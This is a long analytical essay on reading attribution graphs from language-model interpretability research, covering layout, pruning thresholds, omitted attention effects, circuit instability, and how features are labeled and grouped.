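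A causal graph's layout could mislead readers even if all its arrows were correct. If someone drew the smoking graph with lung cancer in the centre and smoking off to one side, a reader who glanced at it might think lung cancer was the most important cause.

Readers used to other diagrams may also expect nodes that are close together to be closely connected. This is usually true in drawings that minimise "stress", the mismatch between how far apart two nodes are on the page and how many edges separate them. Many layout programs try to do this, and Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025) describe stress as one of the most popular layout criteria since the 1980s. But nodes that are close together in an attribution graph may have no close connection.

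### What position and thickness mean in an attribution graph

In an attribution graph, a node's horizontal position shows the token at which the feature was active, and its height shows the feature's layer. The table lists some conclusions readers might draw from these positions and, in graphs where line thickness shows the strength of an edge, from thickness.

| What the reader sees | Justified conclusion | Unjustified conclusion |
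|---|---|---|
| Two nodes next to each other in the same layer | Neither affects the other | They work together |
| One node above another | The higher one doesn't affect the lower one | The higher one matters more |
| One node to the right of another | The one on the right doesn't affect the one on the left | They are related if the tokens are close |
| A node in the middle of the page | Its layer and token are near the middle | Many important paths pass through it |
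| A thick line | The source contributes a lot to the target's input on this prompt | The source has a large effect on the output |

The conclusions that readers can justifiably draw from position follow from how a language model works. Information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, and from a token to itself or to later tokens, so readers can rule out many possible arrows before looking at the lines.

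Nearness in a graph is a poor guide to which features affect each other, because attention can carry information across any number of tokens. In the graph for "NDAG", the features active on "Digital" affect "say D_" features several tokens later, at the end of the prompt. The features for all three letters are at that last position because the model is about to produce its answer there, and they would be there whether or not they affected each other.

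Readers can infer a little about a feature's likely role from its height. Ameisen and colleagues report that features that respond to particular words are common in early layers, more abstract features in middle layers, and features that promote particular outputs in late layers, though these are only tendencies. Height also doesn't show how many steps separate a feature from the output. For example, the "Digital" features are early in the computation, but they connect to the output both directly and through "say D_".

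Line thickness is the easiest of these to misread, because an edge measures only a direct contribution. Suppose feature A contributes 5 to the input of feature B and another source contributes 1, giving B an activation of 6. Each unit of B adds 0.1 to the output score, and feature C adds 1 to the score directly. The line from A to B is five times as thick as the line from C to the output, but removing A would lower the score by only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, provided B stayed active, while removing C would lower it by 1.

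Line thickness alone also doesn't show whether an edge is positive or negative. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model completes the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features related to basketball have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Two equally thick lines from the same box could have opposite effects, so a drawing needs colour or some other marking to tell them apart.

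Some of these rules don't apply to the published figures, because researchers place the boxes by hand. In the underlying graph for "NDAG", the features in "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" are all in layer 13 or later of 18, but the gaps between the boxes don't show this. Ameisen and colleagues warn that in their diagrams of interventions, a box's position doesn't correspond to a token unless they say so. Readers who have learned to use position in the interactive graph have to ignore it in these figures.

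### Pruned graphs and the limits of reading

A typical pruned attribution graph has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. That is at least ten edges per node, and more than 30 times as many edges as the graphs on which Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants failed most of their attempts. Even the pruned graph for the "International Advanced Security Group", with 55 nodes, would be about at the participants' limit if it had six edges per node. The published figure for "NDAG" has about nine boxes, which is well below that limit.

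The comparison isn't exact. Readers of an attribution graph can ignore any path that goes down or to the left, and they can spend much longer studying the graph. But their task is harder than finding the shortest path, because they have to combine the edge strengths along each path and compare the results to see which paths contribute most to the output. A typical pruned graph has so many more edges that it is very unlikely anyone could do this from a static picture.

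Ameisen and colleagues describe a pruned graph as "too much information to interpret all at once", and they designed their interactive viewer for tracing one path at a time. Readers can also select nodes to build a smaller graph and return to parts they have already explored.

The viewer solves several of the problems with large drawings. It shows a node's strongest connections in one place, which is the advantage Larkin and Simon attribute to good diagrams. Crossings no longer matter because the reader doesn't have to follow lines by eye, and saving the selected nodes reduces how much the reader has to remember. People seem to want such help, since a few participants in Yoghourdjian and colleagues' study began tracing paths with the mouse and had to be asked to stop.

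It is less clear how well people understand a large graph that they explore this way. Yoghourdjian and colleagues know of only a few experiments with hundreds or thousands of nodes, and all of them used filtering or grouping, so participants saw only a small part of the graph at once. In a study by Okoe and colleagues, participants could highlight a node's edges in networks of several hundred nodes, but the study compared two formats and didn't set a standard for understanding. Its networks also had far fewer edges than a typical pruned attribution graph.

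Readers still have to decide which connections to follow. In the graph for "NDAG", the three strongest of the 35 inputs to one "say DA_" feature supply only about a quarter of the total strength, and one of those three is an error node, which has no inputs to trace. A reader who follows the three strongest inputs at every node has up to 243 routes (3⁵) after five steps, while one who follows only the strongest has a single route but might miss most of what drives the output.

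Clicking through a graph also makes it easy to stop too soon. A reader who has traced "DAG" back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" has a coherent story and little reason to check the paths from "National", so they may not notice how weak those paths are.

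## What a pruned graph leaves out

Someone who checks every path in an attribution graph still misses the paths that were removed. The argument for graphs therefore depends on a fourth premise, that the cuts do not change the explanation. A pruning algorithm makes most of the cuts, but even the full graph omits parts of the language model's computation.

### How the algorithm chooses

The method of Ameisen and colleagues prunes the nodes first and then the edges:

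1. It replaces the number on every edge with its absolute value and divides it by the total for the target node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Inputs of 1.0 and −0.3, for example, become shares of 0.77 and 0.23.
2. It multiplies the shares along each path from a node to the output and adds up the results for all paths. The sum is the node's influence.
3. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down, as long as their running total is no more than 80% of the influence of all nodes together.
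4. It recalculates the shares and influences using only the remaining nodes, and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence.
5. It ranks the edges by score and cuts at the point where the running total reaches 98%.

Suppose the feature with inputs of 1.0 and −0.3 supplies half of the output's input. The stronger source then has an influence of 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.385 through that feature. If the stronger source also supplies a tenth of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.485. When the graph has several output tokens, the algorithm weights the influence on each token by that token's probability.

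If A is the matrix of shares, the matrix of influences between all pairs of nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, A covers paths of one step, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on.

Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. The 80% includes some influence more than once, because a word and the feature that passes on its signal both get credit for the same path, so it is not a share of the output.

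Pruning with the default settings cuts the number of nodes tenfold, but the graph typically explains only 20% less of the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph explains with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of important nodes' inputs that come from nodes in the graph that researchers can interpret. Inputs from error nodes and pruned nodes lower the score. The table gives the scores for the prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group".

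| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

Adding nodes soon yields smaller gains in completeness. The smallest graph has a completeness of 0.58 with 27 nodes, whereas the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. This is a good reason to prune, but even when a pruned graph scores high, the missing nodes could still change a reader's account.

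Ameisen and colleagues didn't calculate such scores for the hand-drawn published figures. They explain that these figures often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is a maths problem.

### Equal causes on either side of a cut

Suppose twelve causes feed one output directly. One has an influence of 30, another has 20, and the other ten have 5 each, for a total of 100.

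| Node threshold | Causes shown | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Two causes produce the output |
| 80% | 8 | Two large causes and six small ones produce it |
| 100% | 12 | Half of the influence comes from ten equal causes |

At 80%, the graph includes six of the ten small causes. There are 210 ways to choose them, and the choice depends only on how the software sorts equal values. If each small cause were a feature for a different word, two researchers could publish different lists of words for the same output. Readers would also be wrong to think that the four missing causes mattered less than the six in the graph.

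The 50% cut involves no arbitrary choice, but it hides half the influence. When the algorithm recalculates the shares, the two remaining causes count as 60% and 40% of the output's input, as if they were the only causes.

The rule for edges treats ties differently. It keeps every edge that scores at least as high as the one at the cut-off. If the twelve numbers were edge scores, a 50% threshold would keep two edges and a 51% threshold would keep all twelve.

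Exact ties are probably rare in real graphs, but near-ties cause much the same problem, since a tiny difference in influence can decide whether a node appears.

### Opposing causes and hidden routes

Causes that work against each other create another difficulty. Suppose one word adds 40 to the output's score through one feature and subtracts 35 through another. A second word adds 15 through a third feature, so the score is 20. The table shows how much importance each word gets under three scoring rules.

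| | Net effect | Absolute values | Positive edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word (+40 and −35) | 5 (25%) | 75 (83%) | 40 (73%) |
| Second word (+15) | 15 (75%) | 15 (17%) | 15 (27%) |

The net effect is the right measure for someone who wants to know what would happen without the first word, because the score would fall by only 5. But it doesn't show that there are two strong features. Suppressing only the one that adds 40 would change the score from 20 to −20.

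The pruning algorithm uses absolute values, so it would keep the first word. Readers would have to check the signs of the edges to see that a word with 83% of the influence barely changes the result. Ameisen and colleagues mention that researchers can instead set negative edges to zero when calculating influence, but then the feature that subtracts 35 would have no influence.

A threshold can also keep a feature while removing one that opposes it. If the algorithm ranked only the three features, their shares would be 44%, 39% and 17%. The two largest shares add up to more than the 80% threshold, so the algorithm would keep only the feature that adds 40. Readers would see a feature that strongly promotes the output and none that opposes it. A single node rarely has such a large share in a real graph, but an opposing feature can still fall just below the cutoff.

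Pruning can also make an intervention look weaker than it is. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the output directly and another 2 through each of five minor features. If the algorithm removes the minor features, a reader would expect suppressing the main feature to lower the output by 10, but it would lower it by 20. The main feature's rank is still correct, because the algorithm calculates influence before it removes anything, but the reader can't see how half of that influence reaches the output.

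### What is missing before pruning

Restoring every pruned node would still leave gaps. In the method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, the most serious gap is that the graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why attention moved it.

In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so a reader learns that the model copied the name. The reader would want to know why it copied that word, but the graph leaves this out. The likely reason is that "Aunt" came before "Sally" the first time.

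The gap is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly answers "B", for 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers used other methods to find three features that seem to mark correct answers, and showed with interventions that these features play a crucial role. They say they found many cases where leaving out attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

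Error nodes leave another gap, because a reader can't trace influence back past them. When the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", about 61% of the influence on the output starts from the words of the prompt, and the rest starts from error nodes. The gap is larger for unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

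A pruned graph leaves out inactive features, which is a problem when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan. To explain why the model answers a question about him, a reader needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

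### Checking the graph against the model

Researchers use suppression experiments like those on the acronym prompt to check whether the language model works the same way as the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues also ran them for the sum 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and the 8 is the last digit the model would get by adding 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

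They also tested the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be an exact match in order. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's direct edge or activation did, which supports using influence to decide what to prune. But the comparison between features ignored signs, so it would have counted an effect opposite to the predicted one as a success.

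In another test, the researchers made the same change in both models. One layer later, the two responses had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The responses differed more in later layers, especially in size. A graph may therefore accurately show what a feature does in nearby layers but not how strongly it affects an output many layers away.

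The tests in the case studies were less demanding. The researchers usually changed several features together, looked only at the direction of the effect, and reported the layer where the intervention worked best. They acknowledge that the numbers on the edges imply much more precise predictions than these tests checked.

The choice of replacement model also affects the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen activating each other over seven steps, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer. The average path from the prompt to the output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3, but the graph no longer shows the mutual reinforcement. If the language model does use that reinforcement, the more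 readable graph is wrong about how the model works.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Pruning would be easier to justify if each behaviour had one correct small graph. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to examine completely. It had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

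Researchers tested every possible circuit in a neural network by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of which contradict each other. Preferring the simplest explanation did not solve the problem.

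The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The median fell when the researchers trained a network on up to four tasks at once, so a language model, which performs many tasks, may have fewer alternative explanations. But the problem doesn't seem confined to XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

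Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having multiple explanations matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that allows it. Someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR has a problem, because two explanations may include different steps.

The tracing method produces one attribution graph for a given prompt, replacement model and pair of thresholds, apart from ties. This makes the result repeatable, but other graphs may also account for the output.

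Different circuits don't always represent different mechanisms, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model has to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, it should produce "D". They used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others, and ran the search three times for each condition in five models, which gave 75 circuits.

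The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most groups was enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A researcher who compared only the graphs might instead have concluded that the model uses a separate method to copy rare tokens.

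Bayat Makou and colleagues think the differences come from pruning. When several edges can do the same job, the algorithm has to keep some and drop others, and a small difference in the data can change which ones it keeps. The ten equal causes in the invented example are an extreme case of this. To check their method, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed differences finer than whole components, such as those between features.

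Changing the pruning settings can alter a circuit more than changing the data can. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for the circuit that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model uses to complete a year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17". One combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, but had only about three edges in common.

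They also repeated searches on random resamples of the same data. On average across three models and three tasks, two circuits found this way shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Part of this instability comes from imprecise scoring, which researchers can improve. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a scoring method whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling as the leading method's, and often more stable.

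### One prompt or many

Most of these circuits are averages over many prompts, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt's wording, but it can also merge unrelated mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset that mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. The box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But the single circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the separate circuits. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both.

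Readers of the mixed circuit would see one connected graph with a high faithfulness score and no sign that it combines two mechanisms. The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

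Wu and colleagues found that the circuit also depends on the sentence template. In GPT-2 small, circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects fell into two groups by template, and the groups shared almost no edges. They conclude that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. Given the results on copying, a lack of shared edges is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The failed transfers that Rai and colleagues found are stronger evidence.

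A graph of a single prompt avoids mixing mechanisms but is more exposed to noise. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) compared circuits averaged over a dataset with circuits for single sentences, using sentences in which GPT-2 small must work out who receives something. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, an averaged circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset, while circuits for single sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on their own sentence.

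Wu and Barez improved the single-prompt circuits by writing nine paraphrases of each prompt, finding a circuit for each version, and keeping the one that worked best on the original prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits found this way recovered about 60% of a Llama model's performance with 1.3% of its edges. The standard method needed 52% of the edges to do as well. The size of a large graph may therefore reflect the search method more than the model.

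Picking the best of ten circuits could also favor ones that happen to reach the right answer by the wrong route. Wu and Barez found some evidence against this. For one sentence, the circuits had 500 edges each, and 66 of those edges appeared in all of them. But another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one for the original wording, so someone who tried only that wording would not have seen them.

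### How much a small graph recovers

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how large a graph has to be to reproduce a model's output. They tested ten models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on thousands of Wikipedia passages. Their method starts from the output and repeatedly adds the available edge that contributes most to its target, until the graph reaches a chosen size. They then run the model with only those edges.

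| Share of edges kept | Edges in a graph of 5 million | What the graph recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 5,000 | The most likely next token |
| 1% | about 50,000 | 40% to 60% of the probability |

The full graph for 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has about five million edges. The graph has to be about ten times larger again to recover more than 60% of the probability.

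These results support pruning much more for explaining why the model produced its top answer than for explaining why it also gave some probability to other answers. Even the smallest useful graph is large for people to read, since participants in the path-finding experiment began to fail at about 300 edges. That comparison is rough because the pruned graph's edges connect whole components rather than features. A better search might also find smaller graphs.

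Graphs had to be larger when the model was uncertain about the next token or when the next word was rare. The "NDAG" prompt, where the model was 99.2% certain, may therefore be easier to explain with a small graph than typical text is.

### The case for pruning

Nobody can read a graph with millions of edges, so without pruning, readers would realistically have no graph to use. But pruning breaks Scheines's rule that a causal graph must include common causes, because it removes any node with little influence, even one that is a common cause of two remaining nodes. Leaving out a common cause could create false arrows in a graph inferred from correlations. In an attribution graph, however, researchers calculate the edges from the replacement model's weights, so removing a node doesn't change the strength of the edges between the others.

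Much of what pruning removes also seems to make little difference to the output. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, found that a model could still perform its task after they removed many neurons from components that earlier methods had marked as important. They call these neurons irrelevant, but that may be an overstatement. If two neurons do the same job, the model can still perform the task when either one is removed, even though it normally uses both.

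More faithful circuits can also be more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Wu and Barez used circuits to find gender-related features in GPT-2 small, then removed those features in sentences where the model strongly favoured "he" or "she" according to stereotype. From a starting difference in probability of 0.542, the most faithful of ten circuits reduced the bias by an average of only 0.063, and the least faithful by only 0.011.

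Researchers also don't have to commit to a single size. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of components to work at every cut-off at once. Each small circuit is then part of all the larger ones, so a reader could start with a few components and add more without discarding any. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, their method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry.

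The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for the strongest paths to an answer the model is confident about, especially if those paths remain when researchers change the threshold or the wording. It is false for prompts where the important computation happens in attention, because the graph is incomplete even before pruning. It is also risky to conclude from a pruned graph that something has no effect, since a missing arrow may mean that there is no influence, that the influence fell just below the threshold, or that it acts through attention. These studies tested circuits rather than readers, so we don't know how often people draw the wrong conclusion from a missing arrow.

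### What a caption should disclose

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend that researchers report how stable a circuit is, justify their settings, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if circuits from at least 100 resamples of the data share more than 80% of their edges on average. An attribution graph is built from a single prompt, so there is no dataset to resample, but researchers can rebuild it for paraphrases of the prompt and mark the paths that recur.

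For an attribution graph, a useful caption would state:

- the thresholds for nodes and edges, and how many of each remain
- the completeness score, and how it changes at a looser threshold
- whether nodes just below the cut have almost the same influence as nodes just above it
- how much influence comes from error nodes
- that the method held attention fixed, and which words might act through it
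- which arrows the researchers tested in the language model, how strong the interventions were, and which tests failed
- what they removed by hand, including earlier steps in a chain, since the point where a chain begins can affect which cause people choose to act on

A caption could describe most of what a pruned graph leaves out in a few lines. For the default graph of the "International Advanced Security Group" prompt, it could begin: "This graph has 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A graph with 236 nodes reaches 0.87. Effects on attention are not shown."

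## What the node labels and groups tell a reader

A caption can warn readers about missing nodes and arrows, but readers learn most of what a graph means from its node labels. Researchers add these labels after computing the graph. The fifth premise, that readers know what each node stands for, therefore depends on how well the labels describe the features.

### The Dallas graph without its words

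Lindsey and colleagues introduce their case studies with an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The main paths in their figure are:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin

Readers can see at once that the model works out the state before it names the capital. The researchers found this two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut to the answer. With numbers in place of the labels, the same paths look like this:

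- 1 → 2 → 5
- 3 → 4 → 5

The arrows and their strengths are unchanged, because the formula for an edge uses only activations and weights. The words of the prompt and the output also remain, since they are tokens rather than labels. Readers can still trace group 1 to "Dallas" and group 3 to "capital". They can predict that suppressing group 1 will weaken groups 2 and 5 but not group 4, and experiments by Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this prediction.

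Without the label on group 2, readers can no longer tell that the model uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so the claim of two-step reasoning depends on that label. An unlabeled group 2 could stand for Dallas again. Similar repetition occurred in one version of the Copenhagen graph, where features for the same city activated each other over seven steps.

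Interventions can test some labels. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital, as one would expect from the label. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap shows that group 2 helps determine the answer, but not that it represents a state, because replacing Dallas features with Oakland features could have the same effect. The evidence that it represents Texas comes mainly from the texts that activate its features. The researchers chose their labels before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the words to fit the results.

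### How researchers name a feature

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, noting the words where its activity peaks, and checking which output tokens it promotes. A feature that peaks on mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas". One that peaks on words such as "is" just before a city, and promotes the names of capitals, gets the label "say a capital". Researchers have to decide how many texts to read, how much weight to give the outputs, and how general the name should be.

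These decisions can be difficult even in the Dallas graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes some of its features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One is active on the word "capital" in texts about loans and financial markets. Labeling it "capital" would hide the financial meaning, but "capital (economics)" would look out of place in a graph about geography. Another is active mostly on "Dallas" but also, more weakly, on Texas and its counties, so the boxes for "Dallas" and "Texas" may overlap more than their names suggest.

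The words around a peak may also fail to explain it. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 128 random neurons from each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and calculated how much of the activation came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of it came from further back in the passage.

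A neuron's effects can also be distant from where it is active. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. A person who reads a few highlighted words may therefore learn where a neuron is active, but not why it is active or what it does later. The test used neurons, so the figures may differ for transcoder features.

Comparing a feature's activity across carefully chosen sentences can help show what the feature does. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature that peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, as if it detected that word. Across five other short sentences, it responded by far most strongly to "the" just before "capital city", so Birardi and Paulo named it "Say (capital)". But it also responded to "is" in "The capital city of Texas is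 Austin", so the label leaves unclear whether the feature promotes the word "capital", the names of capital cities, or both.

### How features become boxes

Researchers can merge features into supernodes in very different ways. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a public graph annotated by hand has 21 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo's automated method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". The larger selection has a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the hand-made one.

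ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built, groups neurons by their effects:

1. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely output.
2. It compares two neurons on both lists, which gives an input similarity a and an output similarity c. Negative similarities count as zero.
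3. It combines these as 2ac/(a + c), and averages the result over all prompts in which both neurons appear.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose.

The formula gives a low score unless both similarities are high. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average of the two similarities would be 0.5. This keeps neurons that promote "Austin" apart from neurons that suppress it. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods.

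The groups were not sharply separated, though. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means compact and distinct groups. The number of boxes and the boundaries between them are therefore partly a matter of choice.

The grouping method can change how many steps a reader sees. In an earlier study of the same Llama model, researchers sorted neurons by hand into separate "Dallas" and "Texas" groups. ADAG's 64 groups include one called "Dallas Texas", and no other group active on the Dallas prompt is named after Texas, so readers would see one box instead of two steps. This is probably because ADAG compares neurons by the prompt words they depend on and the outputs they affect, and ignores their place in the chain between them. Switching the "Dallas Texas" group off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, so the group clearly matters.

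### Scoring a label by predicting from it

ADAG also writes and scores the labels. One language model generates descriptions of what activates a group. A second model uses a description and the prompts to predict how much each word contributes to the group's activation. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values, so 1 is a perfect match. ADAG scores descriptions of a group's effect on the output in a similar way.

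Arora and colleagues used this method to compare a human expert's and a machine's descriptions of the eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt.

| Group | What activates it: human | What activates it: machine | Effect on output: human | Effect on output: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
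| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language model did about as well as the expert at describing what activates a group, and better at describing the group's effect. But the comparison favours the model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each description. The judge was also a language model, and it may be able to use another model's wording more easily than a person could.

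The scores are more informative about the labels. "Texas", which the two-step story depends on, scored well on every measure. "Say Austin", the box next to the answer, was among the worst, and neither the human nor the machine scored above 0.60 for describing its effect on the output.

These scores also don't apply to the short names in ADAG's finished graphs. Another language model condenses the scored descriptions into these names. Two tables in the paper's appendix give different names for the same groups. Group 32 is "not[two-word city capitals]" in one and "not[western capitals]" in the other, where "not" means that the group suppresses such answers. A reader could form quite different ideas about the model depending on which name they saw.

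Shortening a description can also hide its flaws. The longer description of what activates the "Dallas Texas" group lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as locations, alongside Dallas and Virginia Beach.

### Labels that predict interventions

A label passes a stricter test if someone can use it to change the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo tried this with groups made by their automated method, probe prompting. The method has a language model write four or five short sentences about the concepts in a prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then sort each feature by where it is most active in these sentences and name it after one of their words.

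The available labels therefore depend on the sentences. The sentences for the Dallas prompt mention only one state, Texas, so a feature that responds to any US state could be mislabeled "Texas". An intervention can expose this mistake, because a feature for states in general should not steer the model towards Austin in particular.

Birardi and Paulo ran the prompt with a city from each of the other 49 states. They suppressed the groups for that city, its state and the state capital, and amplified the corresponding groups from the Dallas graph. If the labels are right, the answer should change to "Austin".

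| Features amplified from the Dallas graph | States where the answer became "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Groups made by probe prompting | 40 of 49 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 of 49 |
| The 100 most influential features, without labels | 6 of 49 |
| Groups made by hand, with the labels shuffled | 0 of 49 |

This is the best evidence in these studies that the labels are informative. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the same features, the swap never worked. The success rates are somewhat inflated, because a state counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers also searched for the best strength. Attempts with the handmade groups amplified an average of 4 features, compared with 97 for probe prompting.

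Swaps between all pairs of states also help show whether the "Texas" group just represents Dallas again. Swapping only the state groups worked in 24.1% of pairs, while swapping only the city groups worked in 8.3%. So the state groups do something that the city groups do not, although they may also have more effect because they are closer to the output.

The results were less consistent on other subjects. With the best combination of groups, swaps succeeded for 72.8% of pairs of states and 77.8% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, but for only 41.7% of pairs of products and founders and 18.9% of pairs of paintings and painters. Some failures suggest that the labels were wrong. When the researchers amplified the "company" groups for Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, the model named the company's product, the Rift, instead of its founder. They concluded that these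 groups represented products, not companies.

### Language models as annotators

Patel and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature from five texts and the tokens the feature promotes, then sort the descriptions into named groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. The same work can take a researcher one to two hours by hand.

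They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Hanna and colleagues' software library. Given a description of each group, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group in one test, and the five texts out of ten that activated one of the group's features in another.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
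| By machine, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| By machine, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini may have led on the first test because it grouped features by comparing written descriptions, and the test uses the same kind of descriptions. People may have grouped features by their role in the graph. On the second test, which uses the texts themselves, people and GPT-5 mini did about equally well. The study also doesn't compare names, because Patel and colleagues used machine-written descriptions even for the groups that people made.

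The second test is close to the one Strevens's account of grasping suggests, but the reader was a language model, so the result doesn't show that people would do as well.

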